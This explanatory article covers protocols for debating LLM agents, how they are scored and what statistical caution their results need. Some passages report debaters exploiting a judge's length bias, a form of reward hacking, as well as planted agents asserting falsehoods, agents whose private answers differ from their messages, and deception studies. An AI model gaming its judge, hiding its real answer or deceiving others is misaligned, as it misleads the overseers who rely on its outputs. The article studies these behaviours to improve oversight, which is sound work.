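# Conversation rules for debating LLM agents: effects on evidence use and manipulation

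## What conversation rules for arguing agents are

Conversation rules for arguing agents govern how language models debate one another. They set what each message must contain, how long it may be, who writes next, which earlier messages the writer can see, and whether the writer may give up its starting position. Researchers usually call the full set of rules a protocol. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to an input text, called a prompt. It becomes an agent when a designer gives it a role, a task and sometimes its own documents, and has it take turns writing messages with others.

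Some designers have agents argue in the hope of getting a more accurate answer to a problem in mathematics or medicine. Others want to simulate a public discussion, or to check the work of an AI system that knows more than the person supervising it. Current models argue fluently without rules. What rules add depends on how the agents work and who settles the argument.

### Agents, transcripts and rounds

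In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, Bo, Hu and Liu (2026) had small groups of agents discuss land use and education. One question was whether public greenways, which are routes for walkers and cyclists away from road traffic, should be built on private farmland. Three agents discussed it, in the roles of a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative. Each ran on a different small open model (Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B) and had its own collection of documents. The researchers compiled these from government reports and the publications of farming, conservation and access organisations, then used ChatGPT-5 to summarise and supplement them.

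At the start of an agent's turn, the software searches the agent's documents. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the three passages closest to the question (in the opening round) or to the discussion so far (in later rounds). It then builds a prompt from the agent's role and task, the question, recent messages from a transcript that all the agents share, the three passages, and any rules. The model generates a message from this prompt. After all three agents have written, the software adds their messages to the transcript, which ends the round. Bo and colleagues ran ten rounds per discussion.

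The model does not change between rounds, and anything an agent appears to remember is text in its prompt. A conversation rule is also just a few lines in that prompt, alongside the role description, earlier messages and source passages, and the model is not guaranteed to prioritize it over the rest.

### Who settles the argument

In group debate, the agents decide on the answer themselves. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave several copies of a model the same problem. Each copy answered alone, then read the others' answers and wrote an updated one, and the copies almost always agreed in the end. On sums with six two-digit numbers, three agents debating for two rounds reached 81.8 percent accuracy. A single copy reached 67.0 percent and a majority vote without discussion reached 69.0 percent, so most of the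 gain came from the exchange rather than from voting. In some cases, the group reached the right answer even though every copy had started with a wrong one.

Du and colleagues also noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. An agent that reads the others' answers may find a good reason in them, or it may simply move towards those answers, which is called conformity. Final agreement alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

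In judged debate, the agents never need to agree, because a separate judge, human or model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange before deciding, and each agent is trained to maximise its chance of winning.

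The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One agent answers Alaska, and its opponent answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this beforehand, and only has to follow one line of argument to a point the judge can assess, rather than survey every merit of both places. A liar has to defend every part of a false account, so an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw.

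Irving and colleagues backed the idea with a formal analogy for idealised judges and a small experiment. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing it pixel by pixel to a judge program that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the images. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the time. This is thin support for debate in words, because the debaters could pick misleading pixels but not invent them, whereas an agent writing prose can invent a statistic. Irving and colleagues treated the central claim as an empirical question, and worried that human judges might side with whatever they already believed.

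Judged debate belongs to scalable oversight, a field that studies how a weaker supervisor can check the work of a more capable AI system. It is usually compared with consultancy, in which one agent argues for one answer unopposed. This baseline goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In the standard form described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the agent is told to argue for the correct answer in half the cases and a wrong one in the rest, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half the time.

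Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with consultancy, using agents that had access to a science-fiction story and human judges who did not. The judges picked the right answer about the story 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy and 60 percent with no help. Such a gap between debate and consultancy may overstate the benefit of debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the agent must defend an answer it would not have given. They use an "open" version in which the agent argues for its own answer.

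Real systems mix these arrangements. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. A single judge agent makes the final decision in 38.4 percent of the designs they counted. The greenways discussion fits neither tradition well. Bo and colleagues' agents do not vote, and no judge declares a winner, though a model scores the messages afterwards for research. A question about paths and farmland also has no answer key, so nobody can test the rules by checking who was right.

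### What a rule can fix

The most familiar rules specify what a message must include. Bo and colleagues compared agents with no rule, a light rule and a structured rule. Under the light rule, agents answer first, then give one or two pieces of evidence, and reply to others if necessary. Under the structured rule, they sort the discussion into four categories before replying. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to support their points with direct quotations from the story, and to bring in new quotations instead of repeating old ones.

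A rule can also set the form of a message. In *HEDGE* (2026), a paper on memory systems for debates among agents, each turn is one of seven moves: propose, support, refute, question, revise, summarise or retrieve. Labels like these let software respond to an agent's latest move. In that system, a refutation opens a side discussion, and the main debate resumes only after the agents resolve the conflict.

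Length limits affect who wins, because language models acting as judges tend to favour longer arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore limited each debater to 150 words per round and a lone consultant to 300, so that a judge would read at most 900 words over three rounds under either protocol.

Conversation rules also determine when each agent writes and what it can see. Agents may write simultaneously, without seeing what the others are writing in that round, or one after another. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used both arrangements for debates about moral dilemmas. In the protocol of *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents speak in a fixed order for four rounds, so only the first of the twelve messages is independent of the others. Motger and colleagues found simultaneous turns in 47.0 percent of designs and sequential turns in 42.4 percent,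 and noted that researchers rarely control the order even though early messages may anchor later ones. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), where agents debate draft constitutions, nobody chose the order. The software loads the agents from a sorted directory, so they run in alphabetical order of file name.

Finally, a rule can allow, require or forbid a change of position. Du and colleagues asked every agent to update its answer after seeing the others' answers. Elasky and colleagues do not let debaters switch sides mid-round. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, an agent that switches loses. If the Alaska agent hears the case for Bali and answers "Hawaii", it has conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. In their digit experiment with six pixels, the honest side won 88.9 percent of games when the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, but 74.4 percent when the program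 could adapt its story during the game.

Whether agents should be allowed to change position depends on the type of debate. Group debate works through agents changing their positions, so a rule against it would defeat the purpose. In judged debate, a debater that concedes leaves the judge with only one side of the case.

### How a rule takes effect

The simplest way to impose a rule is to write it into the prompt and rely on the agents to follow it. All the rules that Bo and colleagues compared work this way. The light rule called for one or two pieces of evidence in every message, but the researchers' measure detected evidence in only 28 percent of messages across the five land-use questions, and in only 13 percent on the greenways question. The measure looks for key phrases from the retrieved passages and probably misses some paraphrases, so the true rate may be higher, but it would have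 to be very much higher for the agents to count as following the rule. Agents can also fail to follow other kinds of instructions. *Can AI agents make law?* reports that two of the six model families it tested failed to sustain an assigned adversarial role, and that agents meant to oppose the others wrote text agreeing with them.

Software can check whether a model has followed some rules. Khan and colleagues' program compared every marked quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified or unverified for the judge. To control length, the program generated several candidate arguments and discarded any outside 70 to 150 words. If too few remained, it truncated the long ones. Such checks are reliable but narrow, because a program can confirm that words occur in a document far more easily than it can confirm that they support the claim beside them.

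The remaining method is to train the agents and reward them partly for obeying the rules. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic arguing that the solution is wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remainder. A critic that ran over its word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess.

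Kenton and colleagues added the limit because, in preliminary runs without it, the critic wrote much longer messages and won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. This is judge exploitation, in which a trained debater learns to win by triggering the judge's systematic errors. It is a form of reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what the score should measure. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain itself. Reward is therefore a strong way to enforce a rule, but it reinforces whatever the judge responds to, and a designer may discover what that is only after a debater has learned to exploit it.

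### The greenways question without rules

This invented exchange contains faults that conversation rules are supposed to prevent. The farmer agent begins, "A path across the fields would split them in two and bring dogs in among the sheep. No farmer wants that." The conservationist agent replies, "Research proves that greenways bring wildlife back within a few years, and every serious expert supports them." The community representative says, "Good points on both sides, but families here need somewhere safe to walk, so we should go ahead." The farmer agent then says, "You are right, the experts are clear. I now support greenways, with proper consultation."

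Each agent had three source passages in its prompt, but none cited them, even though the exchange reads like a productive meeting. The phrase "Research proves" mentions evidence without supplying any, and even an exact quotation might not have supported the claim about wildlife. No agent answered the point about dogs and sheep. The farmer agent changed sides because of an expert consensus that the conservationist agent had merely asserted, and no message gave a reason relevant to the farm.

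Rules for these agents can be judged by whether they improve the use of evidence and whether they limit manipulation. Agents use evidence well when they draw on their sources, quote them correctly and make claims the sources support. Manipulation means swaying a judge or another agent through features of a message that have no bearing on whether its claim is true. A rule may help with one and not the other. For example, a rule that produces more citations could also teach an agent to make a weak claim look stronger by adding a genuine quotation.

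## Choosing what to measure

Bo and colleagues compared their rules by giving each message five scores, then averaging each score over the ten rounds and three agents. Some of the scores have misleading names, so a designer who borrows them needs the exact definitions.

### The five scores

A judge model assigns two of the scores. For responsiveness, it reads the previous and current messages and gives 1 if the current message addresses the previous one and 0 otherwise. For rebuttal, it gives 1 only if the message explicitly opposes the most recent message in the transcript.

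Software scores evidence use without a judge. It searches the message for key phrases from the passages the agent retrieved, and gives 1 if it finds them and 0 if it does not.

The last two scores rely on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Software compares two texts by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists. A cosine of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Non-repetition compares an agent's message with its own previous message:

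non-repetition = 1 − max(string overlap, embedding cosine)

String overlap is how much wording the two messages share. Because the formula takes the larger of the two numbers, an agent loses points whether it copies its earlier words or paraphrases them. Bo and colleagues also mention a penalty for repeated sentence openings, but their formula leaves it out, so anyone repeating the measurement would have to guess its size.

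Stance shift is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the message and the agent's persona description, the part of the prompt that sets out its role and task. A high score means the message is close to the persona, so an agent that shifts its stance should score low.

The judge model, Llama3, also wrote the conservationist agent's messages, so it was scoring some of its own output. Bo and colleagues repeated the scoring with three judge models and found highly consistent results. A quirk of Llama3 is therefore unlikely to explain their findings, but models can agree with one another and still differ from people. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates civic meetings, used a much stronger judge based on GPT-5 to decide whether replies addressed the question. The judge matched individual human labels about 77 percent of the time.

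### Three messages scored by hand

Suppose the farmer agent's persona is "a livestock farmer who opposes public paths across working fields". One of its retrieved passages reads, "Fencing the route halved dog attacks on sheep." In its previous message, the agent wrote, "A path across the fields would bring dogs in among the sheep." The community representative has just said, "Families need a safe way to the village, and the field edge would do."

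The table scores three messages that the farmer agent might write next. The texts, overlaps and cosines are all invented.

| Farmer agent's next message | Responsiveness | Rebuttal | Evidence use | Non-repetition | Stance shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The field edge is where the ewes lamb. A path there would still bring dogs in among the sheep." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| B. "The field edge won't do. Research on dog attacks on sheep shows that fencing makes no difference." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
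| C. "As a livestock farmer with working fields, I now support a public path along the field edge." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Message A has a string overlap of 0.30 and a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the agent's previous message. Non-repetition is 1 minus the larger of the two, so message A scores 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The overlap and cosine similarity are 0.22 and 0.64 for message B, and 0.18 and 0.59 for message C.

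Message A makes a relevant point and sticks to it, but it has the lowest non-repetition score. Message B gets the maximum score for evidence even though it misreports its source. Message C scores closest to the farmer's persona despite abandoning the farmer's position.

### What the scores miss

Message B gets an evidence point because the phrase "dog attacks on sheep" appears in the retrieved passage. The measure does not detect that the passage supports the opposite claim. Messages can also score points by chance, since people discussing a topic tend to use the same phrases. When Bo and colleagues removed the documents from the prompts in their education discussions, agents without a rule still scored 0.09 on evidence use, compared with 0.16 with the full prompt. A designer who keeps this measure should first run the agents without documents and use that score as the baseline.

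The rebuttal score counts only answers to the most recent message. If the farmer agent answers the conservationist after the community representative has written in between, the score is 0 however good the answer is. This penalises an agent for returning to a point that everyone else has ignored. It is also unclear which message is the most recent, because the software adds all three messages of a round to the transcript together. It would be better to show the judge the whole previous round and ask which claim, if any, the new message opposes. This would also show how often agents refer to one another.

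Responsiveness has a ceiling. Bo and colleagues report no average above 0.90, probably because each agent's opening message, one of its ten rounds, has nothing to respond to and scores 0. The overall averages under all three rules were between 0.80 and 0.89, so even a very good rule could hardly have raised them.

Stance shift is a problematic measure because embeddings capture a text's topic much better than whether the text is for or against it. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Across nine embedding models, the negation's similarity to the original was between 0.93 and 0.97. This was higher than the paraphrase's similarity in eight models and equal to it in the ninth. The problem was milder in a larger set of sentences, where the models placed two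 sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent closer together than a sentence and its negation in 77 percent of cases.

Cao did not test the small embedding model that Bo and colleagues used, but the weakness is common in embedding models. *ArguAgent* (2026), which describes a system that groups school students by their arguments, reports that an OpenAI embedding model could not separate "Objects DO change shape" from "Objects DON'T change shape". Labelling the positions with a language model worked better.

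Bo and colleagues' own results support this. In the land-use discussions, agents given documents but no role or task description scored between 0.44 and 0.51 on stance shift, while agents with the full prompt averaged 0.47 or 0.48. The documents were specific to each role, so they probably supplied the role's vocabulary, and that was enough to match the scores of agents told whom to represent. "Closeness to persona" would be a more accurate name for this measure.

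Non-repetition has the same weakness, since an agent that flatly contradicts its last message may appear to repeat it. The measure is also easy to confuse with non-repudiation, especially because Bo and colleagues shorten it to "Non-rep." in their tables. Non-repudiation means that an agent cannot deny or silently drop a claim it has made. An agent that stands by its claims will often restate them, as in message A, and so lose points for non-repetition. If the farmer agent forgot about the dogs and complained about drainage instead, its score would rise. The structured rule's high non-repetition score therefore doesn't show that it made agents more consistent. Measuring non-repudiation requires a record of what each agent has claimed, as in the dialogue system of *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), which tracks commitments and treats a retraction as a separate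 kind of move.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Evidence use has three levels: mentioning a source, quoting it accurately, and making a claim that the source supports. Bo and colleagues' score measures only whether a source is mentioned.

Even strong models can quote a source exactly without fully supporting their claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and back every claim with an exact quotation. Software checked the quotations against the guidelines, and a judge model decided whether they supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. Most of the other claims had partial support. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy,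 but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week.

An agent can get a low support score even when its claims are grounded in what it read. When Zhang and colleagues searched the rest of what Claude Opus 5 had read, they found full support for many more of its claims, which raised the total to 85.1 percent. A designer should therefore have the judge check each claim twice, against the quotation alone and against the whole passage. The first check shows whether a reader could verify the claim from the quotation, and the second shows whether the agent had grounds for it.

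For the greenways discussion, the judge could label each claim as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted by the passage. Message B would then count as contradicted. A thirty-message discussion with two claims per message needs about sixty judgements for each check.

A cheap judge model may check citations about as well as an expensive one. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge models on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many with deliberate errors. The most expensive model cost about fifty times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in how well the models judged support were within the margin of error. Among models with similar overall accuracy, some accepted more bad citations and others rejected more good ones. A lenient judge would make any rule that leads agents to cite more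 look better than it is.

Human checking takes more effort. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with a model judge on whether a claim had full support only 69 percent of the time, and the model was more lenient in 85 percent of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues got closer agreement on their narrower task after two of them each labelled 70 cases by hand. Labelling about that many seems a reasonable minimum for anyone who introduces a model judge.

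Even a claim that is fully supported by its source passage can be wrong, because the source itself may be wrong. A guideline can be out of date, and in Bo and colleagues' experiment ChatGPT-5 had summarised and supplemented the documents, which may have introduced errors.

### Whether the position changed, and why

The simplest way to track an agent's position is to make the agent state it separately from its message. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) did this with 50 political and social questions that, like the greenways question, have no right answer. With every reply, an agent also reported how far it agreed with the previous speaker, its current choice from a fixed list of answers, and its position in a sentence or so. The other agents saw only the reply.

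Tracking the agents' chosen answers separates agreeable language from a change of mind. When Qian told agents to be friendly, they reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies, compared with 10 to 19 percent when told to be hostile. Yet in debates between two agents, they changed their answer in only 4 to 5 percent of turns overall. Measuring the tone of the messages would have suggested large shifts that did not appear in the agents' answers.

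For greenways, the list might be "build", "build only with the farmer's consent" and "do not build". This adds a line or two of text to each message. If a fixed list is too crude, a judge can score each message on a numerical scale from against to for. *Belief Engine* (2026) uses such scores, but treats them only as a proxy for the stance an agent expresses.

An agent may also answer differently in private. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, planted agents in ten-agent discussions to keep asserting a false answer to a factual question. After each round, they asked every other agent the question in a separate call hidden from the group. With three planted agents, the private answer was false in 51.6 percent of turns, but only 19.7 percent of the messages endorsed the false answer. Someone reading only the transcript would have missed most of the false private answers.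 In the greenways discussion, this check would add thirty short calls, one for each message.

None of this explains why an agent changed its position. *Silent Dissent* (2026) points out that counting the agents that changed mixes persuasion with conformity. The count also includes agents that would have changed anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in an experiment where five copies of GPT-4o answered a multiple-choice question. When the copies disagreed, each answered again in three versions of the same turn: without seeing the others' answers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers with reasons.

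In 1,923 of 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In another 960, it kept its answer when alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing the answers without reasons, which is the clearest sign of conformity. In just 487 cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer only when it could read the reasons. Those reasons sometimes misled it, since 146 of these changes went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong.

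Adding the two control conditions to a full exchange would use about 28 percent more tokens, based on Hao and colleagues' counts. In a ten-round discussion, a designer could run the controls only for turns in which an agent changed its chosen answer, rather than at every round. At the rate Qian found, that is one or two turns in a thirty-message discussion. Each condition should run several times, because GPT-4o often gave different answers to an identical prompt. Each model also needs its own baseline, because the share of answers that changed without any outside input was 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark.

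### Right answers and misled judges

Since the greenways question has no answer key, a designer who wants to know whether a set of rules leads to correct answers has to test them on other questions. The designer should score the group's final decision. On the questions where Hao and colleagues' agents disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2 percent after agents reconsidered alone and 45.9 percent after they read one another's reasons, so scoring only the individual agents would have made the exchange look worthwhile. But across all the questions, a majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time in both conditions, and exchanging reasons used 57 percent more tokens.

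Success on exam questions may not predict success in discussions of land policy. A closer test is to write factual questions that can be answered from the agents' documents, such as whether fencing reduced dog attacks, and check whether the discussion ends with the right answers. This mostly takes a person's time to write the questions and confirm the answers.

In judged debate, a gullible judge can still be accurate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever an agent says, including lies. If the agent is free to choose its answer, this judge will do well without checking anything, because current models usually choose correctly. In a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer over 90 percent of the time.

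They propose a measure called the agent score difference. The designer runs each question twice, with the agent arguing once for the true answer and once for a false one, and records how probable the judge finds the agent's answer each time:

agent score difference = log(probability given to the true answer) − log(probability given to the false answer)

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0. A negative difference means the judge is more likely to believe the agent when it lies. The measure needs questions with known answers and up to twice as many runs, and it assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood lies about as well as one that lies without being told to.

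The agents in the greenways discussion can mislead one another, even though there is no judge to mislead. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied deception in simulated customer service, using a method that could be adapted here. The researchers first confirmed that the model knew the relevant facts. A judge model then identified any false claim the agent made to a customer and noted whether the customer detected it. A claim counted only if software could match its wording to a line in the transcript. Similarly, a designer could instruct one greenways agent to assert that fencing makes no difference, give the others the passage that contradicts this, and count how many challenge the claim, ignore it or repeat it. These runs have to be kept separate from the rest, since the planted claim would distort every other score.

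## How much structure to impose: no rules, light rules and structured rules compared

Bo and colleagues ran 150 discussions to compare no rules, light rules and structured rules. Light rules made agents use evidence two or three times as often, and structured rules made their messages less repetitive. Neither kind of rule clearly increased rebuttal, and structured rules probably reduced it.

Half of the discussions were about land use and half about education. The land scenario had the farmer, conservationist and community representative already described. In the education scenario, a rural teacher (Qwen3-8B), an urban parent (Llama3-8B) and a policy maker (Mistral-7B) discussed topics such as dividing limited funds between rural and urban schools. Each scenario had five questions, and the researchers ran each question five times under each rule. Each discussion had thirty messages, so the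 average for one rule in one scenario covers 750 messages from 25 discussions.

### What went into the prompt

Each content block in an agent's prompt (role and task, recent transcript, retrieved passages) has a weight between 0 and 2. The software converts the weight into a one-sentence instruction, with one wording for weights up to 0.85, another for weights above 0.85 and up to 1.25, and a third for higher weights.

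The prompt makes evidence optional when the documents have a low weight. At a medium weight, evidence is preferred, and at a high weight, the agent must list at least two concrete points from the passages before concluding. The agent must also state its stance and priorities first if its role has a high weight, and open with a short summary of recent messages and address unresolved points if the transcript does.

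In the main comparison, Bo and colleagues kept all three weights at 1.0 and changed only the template, the text that states the rules:

- With no rules, the agent got the content blocks and no instruction about order or format.
- The light template told the agent to answer the question directly, then give "1–2 pieces of evidence" from its documents, respond to the discussion "if necessary", and stay within a set number of sentences. The paper doesn't give the number.
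- The structured template told the agent to extract up to three points of each of four types from the discussion: arguments that support the goal, arguments that threaten it, unresolved conflicts, and opportunities for cooperation. The agent then had to write at most three sentences based on these points, "giving priority to citing" its documents.

The label "no rules" may be slightly inaccurate. The paper lists wording for middle weights, including the mild preference for evidence, but elsewhere says the software adds instructions when a weight is low or high. If the prompt included the middle wording, the baseline agents were also mildly encouraged to use their documents.

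### The averages

| Scenario | Rule | Responsiveness | Rebuttal | Non-repetition | Evidence use | Closeness to persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | None | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Land | Light | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Land | Structured | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Education | None | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Education | Light | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
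| Education | Structured | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

On all ten questions, agents used more evidence with the light template than with no rules, and they also repeated themselves more. The structured template produced the least repetitive messages on all ten questions, but it increased evidence use on only eight and reduced it on the other two.

The paper's text contradicts its table on rebuttal rates. Bo and colleagues write that the light and structured templates "show the higher overall rebuttal rates", which they interpret as livelier argument. But their table shows the lowest rate under structured rules in both scenarios. The rate under light rules was slightly above the baseline in the land discussions and slightly below it in the education discussions. The published conference version contains the same sentence and numbers, so a designer who reads only the text could mistakenly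 adopt a structured template to increase rebuttal.

Closeness to persona stayed between 0.47 and 0.51. Bo and colleagues conclude that the templates changed how agents interacted but not their core positions. However, this measure separates support from opposition poorly, so the agents' positions could have moved a good deal without affecting it.

The greenways question departs from the overall pattern because the structured template scored highest on evidence use, at 0.20, compared with 0.13 for light rules and 0.08 for no rules. But each figure comes from only five discussions. When Bo and colleagues varied the weights, the light template's score on this question ranged from 0.13 to 0.45, and the highest value came from a prompt that made evidence optional. These results are too weak a basis for choosing a template for greenways discussions.

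### How certain the differences are

The paper calls the gain in evidence use significant but reports no significance test for it. The standard deviations in its table cannot replace a test, because they describe how much individual messages vary, not how precisely the experiment measured the average.

With 750 independent messages per average, even small differences would be reliable. But messages in the same discussion are not independent. An agent that cites a passage in round three has its own citation in the transcript in round four, and it may well cite the passage again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the standard correction for this, called the design effect:

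design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of messages in a discussion and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of messages by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent messages that would carry the same information. With thirty messages per discussion, a correlation of only 0.10 gives a design effect of about 4, so 750 messages carry as much information as about 188 independent ones.

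Bo and colleagues don't report the correlation, so 4 is an assumption. That value doubles the standard error, the usual measure of an average's uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found increases in a range that includes this doubling. On three language-model tests with groups of related questions, accounting for the groups made standard errors 1.1 to 3.05 times as large.

For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n messages, the standard error of the difference is then:

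standard error = √(design effect × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

For evidence use in the land discussions, the standard error is √(4 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.72] / 750), or about 0.039. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference of 0.18, from about 0.10 to 0.26. The table gives the same calculation for the four most important comparisons with no rules. Its last column shows how large the design effect could be before the interval included zero. The design effect can be at most 30, which happens when every message in a discussion gets the same score.

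| Comparison with no rules | Difference | 95% interval, design effect 4 | Largest design effect it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules, evidence, land | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 21.7 |
| Light rules, evidence, education | +0.14 | +0.06 to +0.22 | 11.1 |
| Structured rules, rebuttal, education | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 | 6.5 |
| Structured rules, rebuttal, land | −0.06 | −0.15 to +0.03 | 1.9 |

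The gains in evidence use remain significant under any plausible assumption about how independent the messages are. The fall in rebuttal remains significant in the education discussions but not in the land discussions, although it would look significant in both if every message were treated as independent.

A designer wants to know how a rule will work on new questions, so a more cautious analysis ignores the number of messages and compares the five question averages in each scenario. Miller recommends such paired comparisons when two systems answer the same questions. The intervals are wider, but the conclusions are the same. Light rules raised evidence use by 0.19 in the land discussions (interval 0.02 to 0.35) and by 0.15 in the education discussions (0.05 to 0.24). Structured rules lowered rebuttal by 0.09 in the education discussions (0.01 to 0.17), but in the land discussions the interval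 ranges from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.09.

Five questions are very few for such an estimate. A formula that corrects for the 25 discussions would not be fully trustworthy either, because this kind of correction tends to make results look more precise than they are when there are too few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

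Comparing three pairs of rules on five measures in two scenarios also makes thirty comparisons, and one or two would probably appear significant by chance even if the rules had no effect. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, handled this better in an experiment on what agents can see and when they write. He ran each protocol on the same 20 economic events with the same five random seeds, and corrected for multiple comparisons. Agents that could see messages from the current round referred to one another more often than agents that saw only the previous round, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and he reported it as inconclusive. Even this analysis may slightly overstate the evidence, because it treats five runs on the same event as separate units.

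The fall in rebuttal in the education discussions would also no longer be significant after a correction for all thirty comparisons. The best evidence that structured rules reduce rebuttal comes from another part of Bo and colleagues' paper, where they repeated the land discussions under thirteen other settings, with different weights or models. In twelve of the thirteen, rebuttal was 5 to 16 percentage points lower with the structured template than with no template. A fall that recurs this often is unlikely to be noise, but these runs all used the same five questions, so they provide little evidence about other topics.

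### Asking for evidence without a template

The experiments with weights show that a designer may not need a template. This table gives evidence use in the land discussions for each wording of the instruction about documents.

| Instruction about documents | No template | Light | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is optional (weight 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Evidence is preferred (weight 1.0) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
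| List at least two points (weight 1.5) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Without a template, the firm instruction raised evidence use from 0.10 to 0.30, about as much as the light template did. Adding the light template to the firm instruction brought no further gain, so the rest of the template (answer first, reply if necessary, keep it short) seems to contribute little to evidence use. The firm instruction also had a similar drawback, as non-repetition fell from 0.43 to 0.30, while rebuttal stayed at 0.28.

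Bo and colleagues interpret the top row as a sign that rules can enforce the use of evidence even when the weight is low. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why agents with the light template used more evidence when told it was optional than when told it was preferred. Perhaps a single clear demand works better than two overlapping ones. However, the difference of 0.11 is only just outside the range expected from chance if the design effect is 4, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from it.

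The instruction about roles had the largest effect on rebuttal. When agents had to state their stance and priorities first, rebuttal rose to between 0.45 and 0.47 under all three rules, and the disadvantage of the structured template disappeared. Some of this extra disagreement may be for show. On the question about farmers' responsibilities in addressing climate change, agents without a template never rebutted one another at the middle weight. With the stronger role instruction, they did so in 41 percent of messages, but the share of messages that addressed the previous one fell from 90 to 72 percent. Evidence use across the five questions also halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Designers can easily increase opposition with this instruction, but they should check what the agents are opposing.

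Bo and colleagues also tried weights that change during the discussion. They assumed that agents should rely on documents early to establish a position and on the transcript later to engage with others. After each round, the software therefore lowers the document weight by 0.1, to no less than 0.5, and raises the transcript weight by 0.1. It then raises an agent's document weight by a fixed step (0.2 in the main version) if the agent's last message used no evidence, and raises its transcript weight by the same step if the message didn't respond to the discussion.

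Without a template, the adaptive weights raised evidence use to 0.18, well below the 0.30 reached by telling agents to list two points every time. Larger correction steps helped somewhat, raising evidence use from 0.15 with a step of 0.05 to 0.21 with a step of 0.4. With the light template, evidence use barely changed (0.29). Evidence use in the final round was lower than in the main experiment, as expected, since the schedule lowers the document weight over time.

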